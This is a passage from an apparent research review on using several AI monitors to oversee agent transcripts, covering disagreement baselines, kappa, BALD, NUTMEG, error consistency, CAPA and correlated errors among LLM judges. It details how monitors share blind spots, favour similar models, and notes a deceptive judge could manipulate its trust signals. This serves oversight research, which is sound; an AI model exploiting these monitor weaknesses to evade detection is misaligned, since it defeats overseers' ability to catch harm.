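| Finding unsafe content in reasoning | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Finding unsafe content in final answers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Checking chatbot responses against a rubric | 0.76 | 0.71 | Not reported |

People agreed with each other more than models did on psychosis, but less than models did on unsafe reasoning and answers. An overseer therefore can't assume that either group will disagree more. Close agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are right, since they may all make the same mistakes.

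Training also affects human agreement. The annotators in *Judge's Verdict* had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before their work counted, and Reese and colleagues rewrote criteria their raters had disagreed on. *Rating Roulette* cites a set of news summaries on which experts' kappa rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Reviewers who are new to a harm policy may disagree much more than these studies suggest.

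### Using a published figure as a starting baseline

A published figure can serve as a provisional baseline if the task, rubric and pair of raters are the same or very similar. It can help a team estimate how many reviewers to hire or notice a problem with its setup. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, for example, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the response reached its length limit before the verdict. A system that recorded those as "no flag" would have counted false disagreements.

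Borrowing an agreement figure from a different setting can make the estimate of expected disagreement badly wrong, as the two monitors in the running example show. At their flagging rates, two monitors that flagged independently would disagree on 4,070 of the 100,000 transcripts. If the overseer borrowed the kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 from *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the expected number of disagreements would be between about 1,380 and 2,160. The monitors actually disagree on 3,948 when working normally, so the alarm would go off immediately.

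Using the split rates as a baseline would cause the opposite problem. The lowest rate, about 10%, would give a baseline of roughly 10,000 splits, but two monitors that each flag 2.078% of transcripts can split on at most 4,156, even if they never flag the same one. The specificity fault in the second monitor produces 6,825 splits, so an alarm set at 10,000 would miss it too.

The same judges using the same rubric can disagree by different amounts in different domains. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), people and two GPT models scored customer-service conversations. On two safety measures, the human scores were 3.1 to 6.1 times the models' scores for telecom conversations, but 1.06 to 1.75 times for retail ones. These ratios use one annotator's scores, though two others also gave high safety scores in telecom.

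Agreement can also differ between studies of similar subjects. *MHSafeEval* (2026), like the psychosis study, covers mental health safety. Its AI judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of responses, but with kappas of only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed with people at a similar rate, 86.7%, but with a kappa of 0.71. A more lopsided mix of verdicts in *MHSafeEval* could explain much of the gap in kappa.

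Within a single domain, a monitor's agreement with the reference scores depends on the type of failure. Apollo found that the same monitor's rank correlation with those scores varied by up to 0.15 between failure types, and its average error by up to 0.9 points. Unwanted deletions were the easiest to score for nearly every model, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. Every session in the dataset contained an inserted failure, whereas most real sessions would be harmless. Disagreement in deployment could therefore differ greatly from disagreement on Apollo's sessions, even with the same models and rubric.

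A new model version can also make an old baseline obsolete. Ayyagari found that, on a benchmark where judges score answers from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 8.33 and Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64. If a monitor's scores shifted that much, many cases near the cut-off would cross it.

After an overseer has replaced the borrowed figure with a count from deployment, they can run each monitor twice on part of the same sample to help explain the disagreements. If a monitor's two runs differ almost as often as the two monitors do, random variation may account for most of the disagreements. If the two runs rarely differ, most of the disagreements come from lasting differences between the monitors.

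## Which disagreements on a single case are legitimate?

The baseline of 3,948 splits is a total for all 100,000 transcripts in the running example, so it doesn't show which transcripts should divide the monitors. A split is unremarkable on a case that divides careful reviewers almost evenly. When nearly all reviewers would give the same verdict, a split suggests that a monitor has made a mistake or detected something the others missed.

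### Expected disagreement on one case

If a share p of all qualified reviewers would flag a transcript, two reviewers chosen at random from that whole group will disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). The probability that the first flags it and the second doesn't is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely.

If p is 0.5, two random reviewers disagree half the time, the highest rate possible for any p. If p is 0.02, they disagree 3.9% of the time (2 × 0.02 × 0.98).

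A single correction for the whole set doesn't account for this difference. Suppose p is 0.5 for 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts and 0.02 for the rest. Two random reviewers would split on about 500 of the contested transcripts and 3,881 of the others, an overall rate of 4.4%. Against that average, every split looks equally surprising, even though half of all reviewer pairs would split on a contested transcript. Kappa has the same limitation because it also applies only to the whole set.

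With enough reviewers, an overseer can compare observed and expected disagreement on one case. Ten reviewers form 45 pairs. If five reviewers flag a transcript, 25 of the pairs (56%) disagree. That is close to the 50% expected if each reviewer has a 0.5 probability of flagging it, and far above the 3.9% expected if that probability is 0.02. Two reviewers provide much weaker evidence, because a single pair can only agree or disagree.

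The value of p also depends on who counts as qualified. General reviewers might divide evenly over an agent's handling of medical records, while nearly all privacy lawyers would flag it. The formula also assumes that reviewers are interchangeable, but two fixed monitors that differ in strictness might disagree about the same transcript every time.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Nobody knows p for a new transcript, so an AI judge that predicts the next reviewer's verdict has two kinds of uncertainty. The first, ambiguity, would remain even if the judge knew p exactly. The second, ignorance, is uncertainty about p itself, and it shrinks as more verdicts come in.

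A judge can put the chance of a flag at 50% on two transcripts for different reasons. On the first, it has strong evidence that reviewers are evenly divided. On the second, it has evidence that nearly all reviewers agree, but it doesn't know whether they would flag the transcript, so p, the share who would, is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.98.

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict runs from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when it is a coin toss:

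ignorance = entropy of the average p − average entropy over the possible values of p

The first term is total uncertainty and the second is ambiguity. For the first transcript, ignorance is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the second, the entropy is 0.14 bits whether p is 0.02 or 0.98, so ambiguity is 0.14 bits and ignorance is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits. One more reviewer's verdict would nearly settle the second case but would reveal almost nothing about the first.

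This formula is known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), a method that Neil Houlsby and colleagues published in 2011 for choosing which examples to label next. Like the comparison with ten reviewers, it subtracts the disagreement that ambiguity alone would produce. The calculation also works with split probabilities in place of entropy. Total uncertainty is then 0.5 for both transcripts, and expected disagreement is 0.5 for the first and 0.039 for the second, which leaves ignorance of 0 and 0.46.

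Applying the formula directly to a panel of monitors could mislead an overseer. As Wawer and Chudziak explain, the standard version for several models counts each model's own uncertainty as ambiguity and all disagreement between models as ignorance. If two monitors confidently give opposite verdicts because they weigh privacy differently, the formula counts the whole split as ignorance, even though more information might not change either verdict. Wawer and Chudziak also cite research in which estimates of ambiguity and ignorance were strongly correlated in practice, which casts doubt on how well the formula separates them.

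### An AI judge tested on dice and human labels

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) avoids that problem by estimating how a pool of human experts would vote. An AI judge first predicts the share of experts who would give each label. A statistical model then sets how many real labels the prediction is worth, a quantity called trust, and adds any labels experts have already given.

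For example, suppose the judge predicts that 80% of experts would flag a case, and the model counts this prediction as five labels, four flags and one non-flag. If two experts then decline to flag the case, there are four flags and three non-flags, and the estimate of p falls to 57%. Total uncertainty is 0.99 bits, of which about 0.10 is ignorance. With ten times as much evidence in the same proportions, total uncertainty would still be 0.99 bits, but ignorance would be only 0.01. A system that ranked cases by total uncertainty would rank the two cases equally, although another label would be far more useful in the first.

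Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions contained no information about the bias, and others nearly revealed it. Up to ten actual rolls of each die served as the expert labels.

Because Lail knew the biases, he could check each estimate against the truth. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with true ambiguity. Estimated ambiguity had a correlation of 0.45 with true ambiguity and −0.12 with error. As the number of rolls increased, estimated ignorance fell by almost three-quarters, while estimated ambiguity barely changed.

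The judge's own confidence was no substitute, because it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when the description was detailed enough for almost perfect predictions.

The dice test was easier than real oversight because the statistical model was given how informative each description was. Total uncertainty also correlated with error at 0.57, so separating out ignorance added little.

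The second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences from a dataset called ChaosNLI. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Lail revealed between zero and ten of these labels per pair, and had several rules each choose 10% of the pairs for further labelling. He measured error by adding up the gaps between the estimated and actual shares of the three answers, which gives a number from 0 to 2 for each pair. The table shows how much error each rule removed in total:

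| Which 311 pairs to label next | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Greatest expected benefit from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Ranking pairs by total uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, probably because it kept selecting pairs on which people really disagreed. Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error, but simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The model's estimate of the judge's reliability was about the same for every pair, with each prediction worth roughly five labels, so ignorance depended almost entirely on how many labels a pair already had.

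The 15.0 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lail had planned to base the main comparison on expected benefit, but the results were inconclusive on whether that rule beats total uncertainty. Even the best rule removed only about 0.05 points of error per pair it selected.

In the running example, hardly any of the 100,000 transcripts would have a human verdict, and the fewest-labels rule cannot rank transcripts that all have zero labels. Ranking by ignorance could still work, but only if the system can tell which transcripts the judge should be trusted less on. Lail has shown this only for dice and simulated data. He also notes that the method has no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates the signals behind its trust score.

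### Separating viewpoint from error

Human raters sometimes disagree in consistent patterns. Suppose a company's security reviewers flag any agent that copies customer data to a test server, while its product reviewers accept this if the server is internal. If product reviewers outnumber security reviewers four to one, a statistical model that assumes one right answer per case will score the security reviewers as unreliable.

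*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that allows each group its own right answer. In the model, a rater gives their group's answer with a certain probability, which represents the rater's competence, and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always answering no. Fitting the model gives the group answers and competence levels that best explain all the ratings. A security reviewer who flags the same cases as the other security reviewers would get a high competence score, even if the product reviewers disagree.

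Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other. Each of 500 items received five ratings. NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes one right answer. But the simulated raters behaved much as NUTMEG assumes, which should have helped it.

Recovering a small minority's answers takes many more ratings per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15.

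On real data, the benefit depended on the task. Ivey and colleagues used NUTMEG to clean up human ratings before training classifiers on them. This improved predictions of how different demographic groups would rate politeness, but did not significantly improve them for offensiveness. They suggest that the offensiveness ratings did not vary systematically between groups. That would fit the PluriHarms study, in which raters' backgrounds also explained very little.

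An overseer could also group monitors by developer, since the Claude models in Apollo Research's test tended to give low scores. But NUTMEG counts whatever a group consistently answers as right for that group, so it would treat a blind spot shared by every Claude monitor as a viewpoint. NUTMEG can show that a disagreement is systematic, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Predicting disagreement from the text

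An overseer could set a separate baseline for each transcript if its text were enough to predict how much reviewers would disagree. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict from a comment's text how widely its ratings would vary. They used three large sets of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hate speech or toxicity.

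Rank correlations between predicted and actual variation in ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.45. This is strong enough to sort comments roughly by how contested they are, but too weak for a precise baseline. The correlations may be low partly because most comments had only four or five ratings, which made the measured variation unreliable. Correlations were highest for hate speech, where comments had about 11 ratings on average.

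Variation alone doesn't show whether raters form opposing camps, so Zhang and Çöltekin also defined an opposition index:

opposition index = 2 × (smaller of the shares giving low and high ratings) × (1 − share giving middle ratings)

The index is 1 when half the raters choose the low end and half the high end, and 0 when at least one end gets no ratings. One comment criticised men for calling their girlfriends derogatory names, and quoted the names. Three raters called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, which gives an index of 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

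The models did worst on the most polarised comments. When the true index was close to 1, they typically predicted about 0.4. If no rater chose the middle of the scale, an index of 0.4 would mean that raters divided 20% to 80%. The expected split rate would then be 32%, but the true rate is close to 50%. An alarm based on these predictions would therefore flag splits too readily in the cases where splits are most normal.

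Zhang and Çöltekin suggest several reasons for this shortfall. Highly polarised comments were rare in two of the datasets, and a few careless ratings can make a comment look polarised when it isn't. Some polarisation also comes from the raters' politics or experience, which no model can infer from the comment.

### Five agents with different values

Another approach is to have AI agents argue from different values and see whether they disagree on the same cases as people. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a 2026 workshop poster, Wawer and Chudziak gave five copies of one model different instructions. Each copy's instructions emphasised a different concern: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression or legal standards. Each agent read 600 social media posts from a hate speech dataset, explained its reasoning and decided whether to keep or remove each post.

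One post complained that unnamed people had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we" had built. The harm and community-norms agents voted to remove it. The other three voted to keep it, partly because it named no protected group and made no direct threat. All five discussed similar features of the post but weighed them differently.

Wawer and Chudziak predicted that people would disagree most about posts like this, where the agents reasoned similarly but reached different verdicts. They measured how similar the written explanations were and sorted the posts into four categories:

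| Agents' reasoning | Agents' verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 85 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 361 | 0.76 |
| Similar | Same | 23 | 0.67 |
| Different | Same | 131 | 0.36 |

The averages fell in the predicted order, but the gap between the top two categories was not statistically significant. The poster therefore concludes that the four expected levels reduce to two, one for agreement and one for disagreement. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, a companion paper by Wawer and Chudziak (2026), reports slightly different averages and describes the order as preserved. It recommends sending a post to a person if the agents reason similarly but reach different verdicts, and gathering more context if their reasoning differs too. The case for treating these two kinds of split differently is weak if people disagree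 about them almost equally.

The poster also tested how well the categories find the 200 posts that people disagreed about most. It scored each method with F1, which combines the share of contested posts found with the share of escalated posts that were contested. The categories scored 0.55. A simpler rule, based only on how much the agents' reasoning differed, scored 0.50, the same as escalating all 600 posts would have. The simpler rule found more of the contested posts, 91.5% compared with 84.5%, but only by escalating more posts.

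Wawer and Chudziak got stronger results in a larger follow-up, which used 1,000 posts and chose the cut-offs on separate data. The categories scored 0.59 and the simpler rule scored 0.51. Escalating every post would have scored about 0.40, because only a quarter of the posts counted as highly contested. Two other models produced similar gains. The gain disappeared when all five agents received identical instructions, so the method seems to depend on giving agents different values, not just on running a model several times.

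Even this result concerns only whether people disagree. People may have disagreed about the post on unnamed "people" because they value free speech differently, or because nobody knew whom the post meant. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between these two causes.

### When correct programs disagree

Raters can also split on a case when they almost completely agree. Engineers met this problem in N-version software, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voting system compares the results. *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) named one way correct programs can disagree.

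Suppose a valve should open when the temperature reaches 100 degrees. Computers store most decimals only approximately, and programs that do the same calculation in different orders can get slightly different results. One program might calculate 99.9999 degrees and another 100.0001. Both are accurate enough to meet the specification, but only the second opens the valve. The textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation* treats this as a fundamental limit on using votes to detect errors.

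In the software guide arc42, *n version redundancy* recommends tolerance bands so that the voting system ignores small numerical differences. This works if the system compares temperatures, but not if it receives only "open" or "closed", because the programs have already turned a tiny difference into opposite actions.

The same thing happens when a cut-off turns a monitor's score into a flag, as in the one-point split over the production pipeline. If small variations in the score are equally likely to put a transcript above or below the cut-off, p is 0.5 for that transcript, even if the raters fully agree about what happened and roughly how serious it was.

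Overseers should therefore keep the scores as well as the flags, because a one-point difference is weak evidence that either monitor has failed. But a normal disagreement can still involve a serious incident, and overseers who ignored all one-point differences would have dismissed the pipeline case.

### Poor rubrics and outvoted experts

Calling a split legitimate can excuse a bad rubric. If a policy doesn't define "sensitive data", half the reviewers may flag an agent that copies a list of work email addresses. An overseer who measures p under that policy will get 0.5 and may conclude that the case is inherently contested, when a one-sentence definition could settle it.

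Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the meaning of a disagreement depends on the task. If two people count the words in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, both may be answering carefully from different experiences. Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies in which researchers check whether clearer instructions would remove each disagreement.

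An overseer could test whether a rubric is causing disagreement by rewriting the disputed rule and giving the same cases to new reviewers. If the splits mostly disappear, much of the ambiguity came from the rubric. But higher agreement doesn't prove that the new rule is better. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that classified television violence and worked hard to get its raters to agree. It succeeded, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A monitoring rubric could fail in the same way, for instance by counting every deleted file as equally serious.

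The opposite danger is that the outvoted reviewer is right. The share p of reviewers who would flag a case can be very different from the share who should. Suppose a long transcript contains a command that disables the backups, and only 2% of reviewers would notice it and flag the transcript. If one of them reviews it with nine others, the other nine will probably all leave it unflagged. A majority vote would discard the warning, and so would an overseer who attributed the split to a difference of opinion. Xu and Jurgens warn that true experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks, and that majority votes can hide the views of minority groups.

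The reviewers' reasons can help show whether a disagreement is legitimate. If the lone reviewer points to the backup command, anyone can check the log, and an overseer should settle factual disputes like this before calling any split legitimate. In the website token case, the models agreed on the facts and differed only over how much those facts mattered. Whoever is responsible for the policy needs to decide splits of this kind. If the same group of reviewers loses every such decision, that person should check whether the policy overlooks a harm that this group is better placed to see.

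## What do split and unanimous verdicts say about actual harm?

A disagreement that careful reviewers would consider normal can still involve real harm. In the running example, about one split verdict in 123 does. That figure depends on how rare harm is, how accurate the monitors are and how often they make the same mistakes. Overseers usually know least about the shared mistakes, because the monitors don't disagree when they make them.

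### The probability of harm for each pair of verdicts

Bayes' rule turns the monitors' error rates into the probability that a transcript is harmful, given their verdicts:

odds of harm after the verdicts = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a set of verdicts is their probability on a harmful transcript divided by their probability on a harmless one. Before anyone reads a transcript, the odds of harm are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. Splits occur on 32% of harmful transcripts and 3.92% of harmless ones, which gives a ratio of about 8.2. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of about 8.2 to 999 after a split, a probability of 0.8%.

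| Verdicts | Harmful transcripts | All transcripts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 64 | 104 | 1,600 | 62% |
| Exactly one flags | 32 | 3,948 | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| Neither flags | 4 | 95,948 | 1/24 | 1 in 24,000 |

A transcript with a split verdict is about eight times as likely to be harmful as a random one, but more than 99% of these transcripts are still harmless. At ten minutes per transcript, an overseer would spend about 21 hours reading split cases for each harmful one found, compared with 167 hours reading transcripts at random. Whether reading the split cases is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed incident would do.

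If an overseer knows only that one monitor has flagged a transcript, the probability of harm is 3.8%. That rises to 62% if the second monitor also flags the transcript and falls to 0.8% if it doesn't. In a split, the verdict against harm largely cancels the verdict for it.

These probabilities hold only at the example's prevalence. On a test set where half the transcripts are harmful, 16,000 of the 17,960 splits, or 89%, involve harm. The likelihood ratio for a split is 8.2 in both settings, but a team that expected the same 89% in deployment would greatly overestimate how often splits involve harm.

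### When both monitors miss the same cases

The example so far assumes that one monitor's miss doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose instead that each monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts, but both miss the same 20. They then agree on every harmful transcript, so none produces a split. An overseer who escalated every split would spend about 653 hours on review and find no harmful transcripts.

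The split count would not reveal the problem. It falls from 3,948 to 3,916, well within random variation.

With one monitor, 1 in 4,900 unflagged transcripts is harmful. Adding a second monitor with independent errors lowers this to 1 in 24,000 among transcripts that neither flags. If the second monitor misses the same cases as the first, the rate is 1 in 4,800, so its agreement adds no reassurance. A split verdict is weak evidence of harm, but a unanimous verdict of safety is also weaker evidence than it appears. Any single unflagged transcript is still very unlikely to be harmful, but the number of incidents that nobody reviews rises from 4 when the monitors' errors are independent to 20 when they miss the same cases.

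### Error consistency

Cohen's kappa is a poor guide to shared mistakes because it calculates expected agreement from how often each rater flags. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used each rater's accuracy instead. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures, so they counted how often two raters were both right or both wrong:

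expected overlap = first accuracy × second accuracy + first error rate × second error rate

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The score is 0 if two raters' errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and 1 if the raters are always right and wrong on the same cases. Networks with different designs scored high when compared with one another. Networks compared with people scored little above 0, although people were fairly consistent with other people.

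When two raters give yes-or-no verdicts, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency therefore uses the same observed agreement as kappa, 96.05% in the running example, and differs only in the agreement it expects by chance. Each monitor is right on 97.98% of transcripts, so independent errors would produce about 3,955 splits. The monitors produce 3,948, which gives an error consistency of 0.002. A score this close to 0 is good news here because it means the monitors' mistakes hardly overlap. Their kappa of 0.03 doesn't measure that overlap, though it looks alarming.

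If the monitors miss the same 20 harmful transcripts, error consistency across all transcripts rises only to 0.01, because false flags far outnumber misses. On the 100 harmful transcripts alone, it rises from 0 to 1. An overseer who wants to detect shared misses should calculate error consistency on transcripts known to be harmful.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret a score of 0.5 between two equally accurate raters as what would result if one copied half of its answers from the other and gave the rest independently. If the raters' accuracies differ, the score cannot reach 1. It is 0 whenever exactly one rater is perfect, and undefined when both are. In the paper's simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, so a test on a few dozen harmful transcripts would reveal only extreme overlap.

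### CAPA

Error consistency has two further limitations when questions have several possible answers. It counts two different wrong answers as an overlap, and it ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address both with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer:

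observed agreement = the average over questions of the sum, over all answers, of first model's probability × second model's probability

expected agreement = c₁ × c₂ + (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × the average of 1 / (number of answers − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct answer. The final factor in the expected agreement is the chance that two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would pick the same one. Suppose every question has four answers and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.7. The expected agreement is then 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25.

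For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency. Probabilities matter when a verdict is close. If one monitor puts the chance of harm at 51% and another at 49%, their yes-or-no verdicts conflict completely, but their observed agreement under CAPA is 0.50.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more similar. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, which suggests that difficulty was not the main reason for the trend.

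Nine AI judges also marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A monitor might likewise overlook mistakes by an agent built on a similar model.

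### How many shared errors to expect

Two models may give the same wrong answer because they have similar flaws, or because the question has one tempting wrong answer. Studies of shared errors therefore need a baseline, just as disagreement alarms do.

The simplest baseline assumes that models choose at random among the wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied this baseline to 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than the baseline predicts. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

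Random choice is too low a baseline if models favour certain answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found, for example, that two OpenAI models chose option D unusually rarely, whatever answer stood there. To allow for such habits, he shuffled the wrong answers among the questions while keeping how often each model chose each letter. He then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions:

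| Comparison | Same wrong answer when both err | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

Ding's comparison was exploratory. Each percentage comes from only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Opus is not statistically significant. His baseline also doesn't account for questions that have a particularly tempting wrong answer.

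Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated that temptation from the other models in their study. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and looked at cases where at least one of two models was wrong. If the two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, the share of those cases in which both should give the same wrong answer is:

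expected share = e₁ × e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁ × e₂) × h

The fraction gives the chance that both are wrong when at least one is, and h is how often wrong answers from the remaining models match each other. Yes-or-no verdicts allow only one wrong answer, so h is 1. Each monitor in the running example misses 20% of harmful transcripts, so the expected share is 0.04/0.36, or 11%. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 harmful transcripts, at least one monitor misses 36 and both miss 4, which matches the expected share. If they miss the same transcripts, the share is 20 out of 20, or 100%.

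Tieman and Markou converted the excess over this baseline into a shared-error score with the same form as kappa. They also measured how similarly two models write by how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together, adjusting for character frequency. The average shared-error score was 0.17 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 among those that wrote least alike. The relationship was modest, but it held after they accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. An overseer could use writing similarity to shortlist monitors without labelled cases, though nobody has shown that monitors chosen this way catch more harm.

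The random-choice and shuffled baselines concern only which wrong answer models choose. For yes-or-no monitors, two wrong verdicts on the same transcript always match, so the 60% from Helm does not measure how often monitors miss the same harm. Correlations between errors are more relevant.

### What a unanimous panel is worth

If errors are correlated, adding judges to a panel provides less information than the number of votes suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

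effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged how the sentences in each pair were related. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6.

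The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided people, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. However, differences in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

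Newer models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. The table shows the results on 400 general comparisons and 300 from a safety dataset:

| Panel | Average accuracy, general / safety | Correlation between errors, general / safety | Effective number of judges, general / safety |
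|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open-weight models | 66% / 65% | 0.20 / 0.29 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% / 71% | 0.56 / 0.60 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and the five open-weight models | 78% / 67% | 0.19 / 0.25 | 3.8 / 3.1 |

On the general comparisons, GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They are still far better judges than the open-weight models, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On the safety comparisons, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for theirs. Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number of judges measures independent information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

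Choosing monitors from different companies may not solve the problem. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, error correlations were 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between using frontier models from one provider and using them from several.

The running example shows how correlations like these could affect an alarm. The third column below assumes a correlation of 0.56 for both misses and false flags. That figure comes from a different task, so the results are only illustrative.

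| | Independent errors | Same misses, independent false flags | Both kinds of error correlated at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | 3,948 | 3,916 | 1,737 |
| Harmful transcripts that split | 32 | 0 | 14 |
| Harmful transcripts that neither flags | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| Transcripts that both flag | 104 | 120 | 1,209 |
| Probability of harm if both flag | 62% | 67% | 6% |
| Probability of harm after a split | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
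| Probability of harm if neither flags | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 7,500 |

With a correlation of 0.56, each monitor is exactly as accurate as before, but the number of splits falls by more than half and the number of harmful transcripts that neither monitor flags triples. An overseer might mistake the drop in splits for a sign of better monitors. Double flags also become much less informative, because the monitors now raise many of the same false flags. An overseer who treats two flags as near-proof of harm would be wrong 94% of the time.

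### Consistent answers can be wrong

Repeated answers from one model are even less independent than answers from different models. Most of Ding's study concerned this kind of agreement. 53 students asked three GPT-4.1 models difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 times per question, and collected 265,000 answers. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 itself gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its runs, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall on the same questions, and 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong.

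More consistent answers were still more likely to be right in every test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers repeat. They simulated independent answers from a model that prefers certain answers to each question. These preferences alone accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majority answers in science and 59% to 78% in mathematics, so asking a model again mostly reveals the same preference.

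Different models can also share a preference that people do not. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, studied 100 moments in online mathematics lessons when a pupil had gone wrong. Two researchers and three AI models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chose among five possible causes or said that the transcript did not contain enough information. The kappas were:

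| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| A model and the researchers' agreed labels | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| The models' majority vote and the researchers' agreed labels | 0.57 |
| The two researchers, before they discussed their differences | 0.59 |

The models' most common mistake was to diagnose a conceptual misunderstanding. In one transcript, the recording cut out before the pupil finished a calculation. The researchers judged the cause impossible to identify, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual misunderstanding. The researchers found too little information for a diagnosis in 21 cases, while each model reported this in only 9 or 10.

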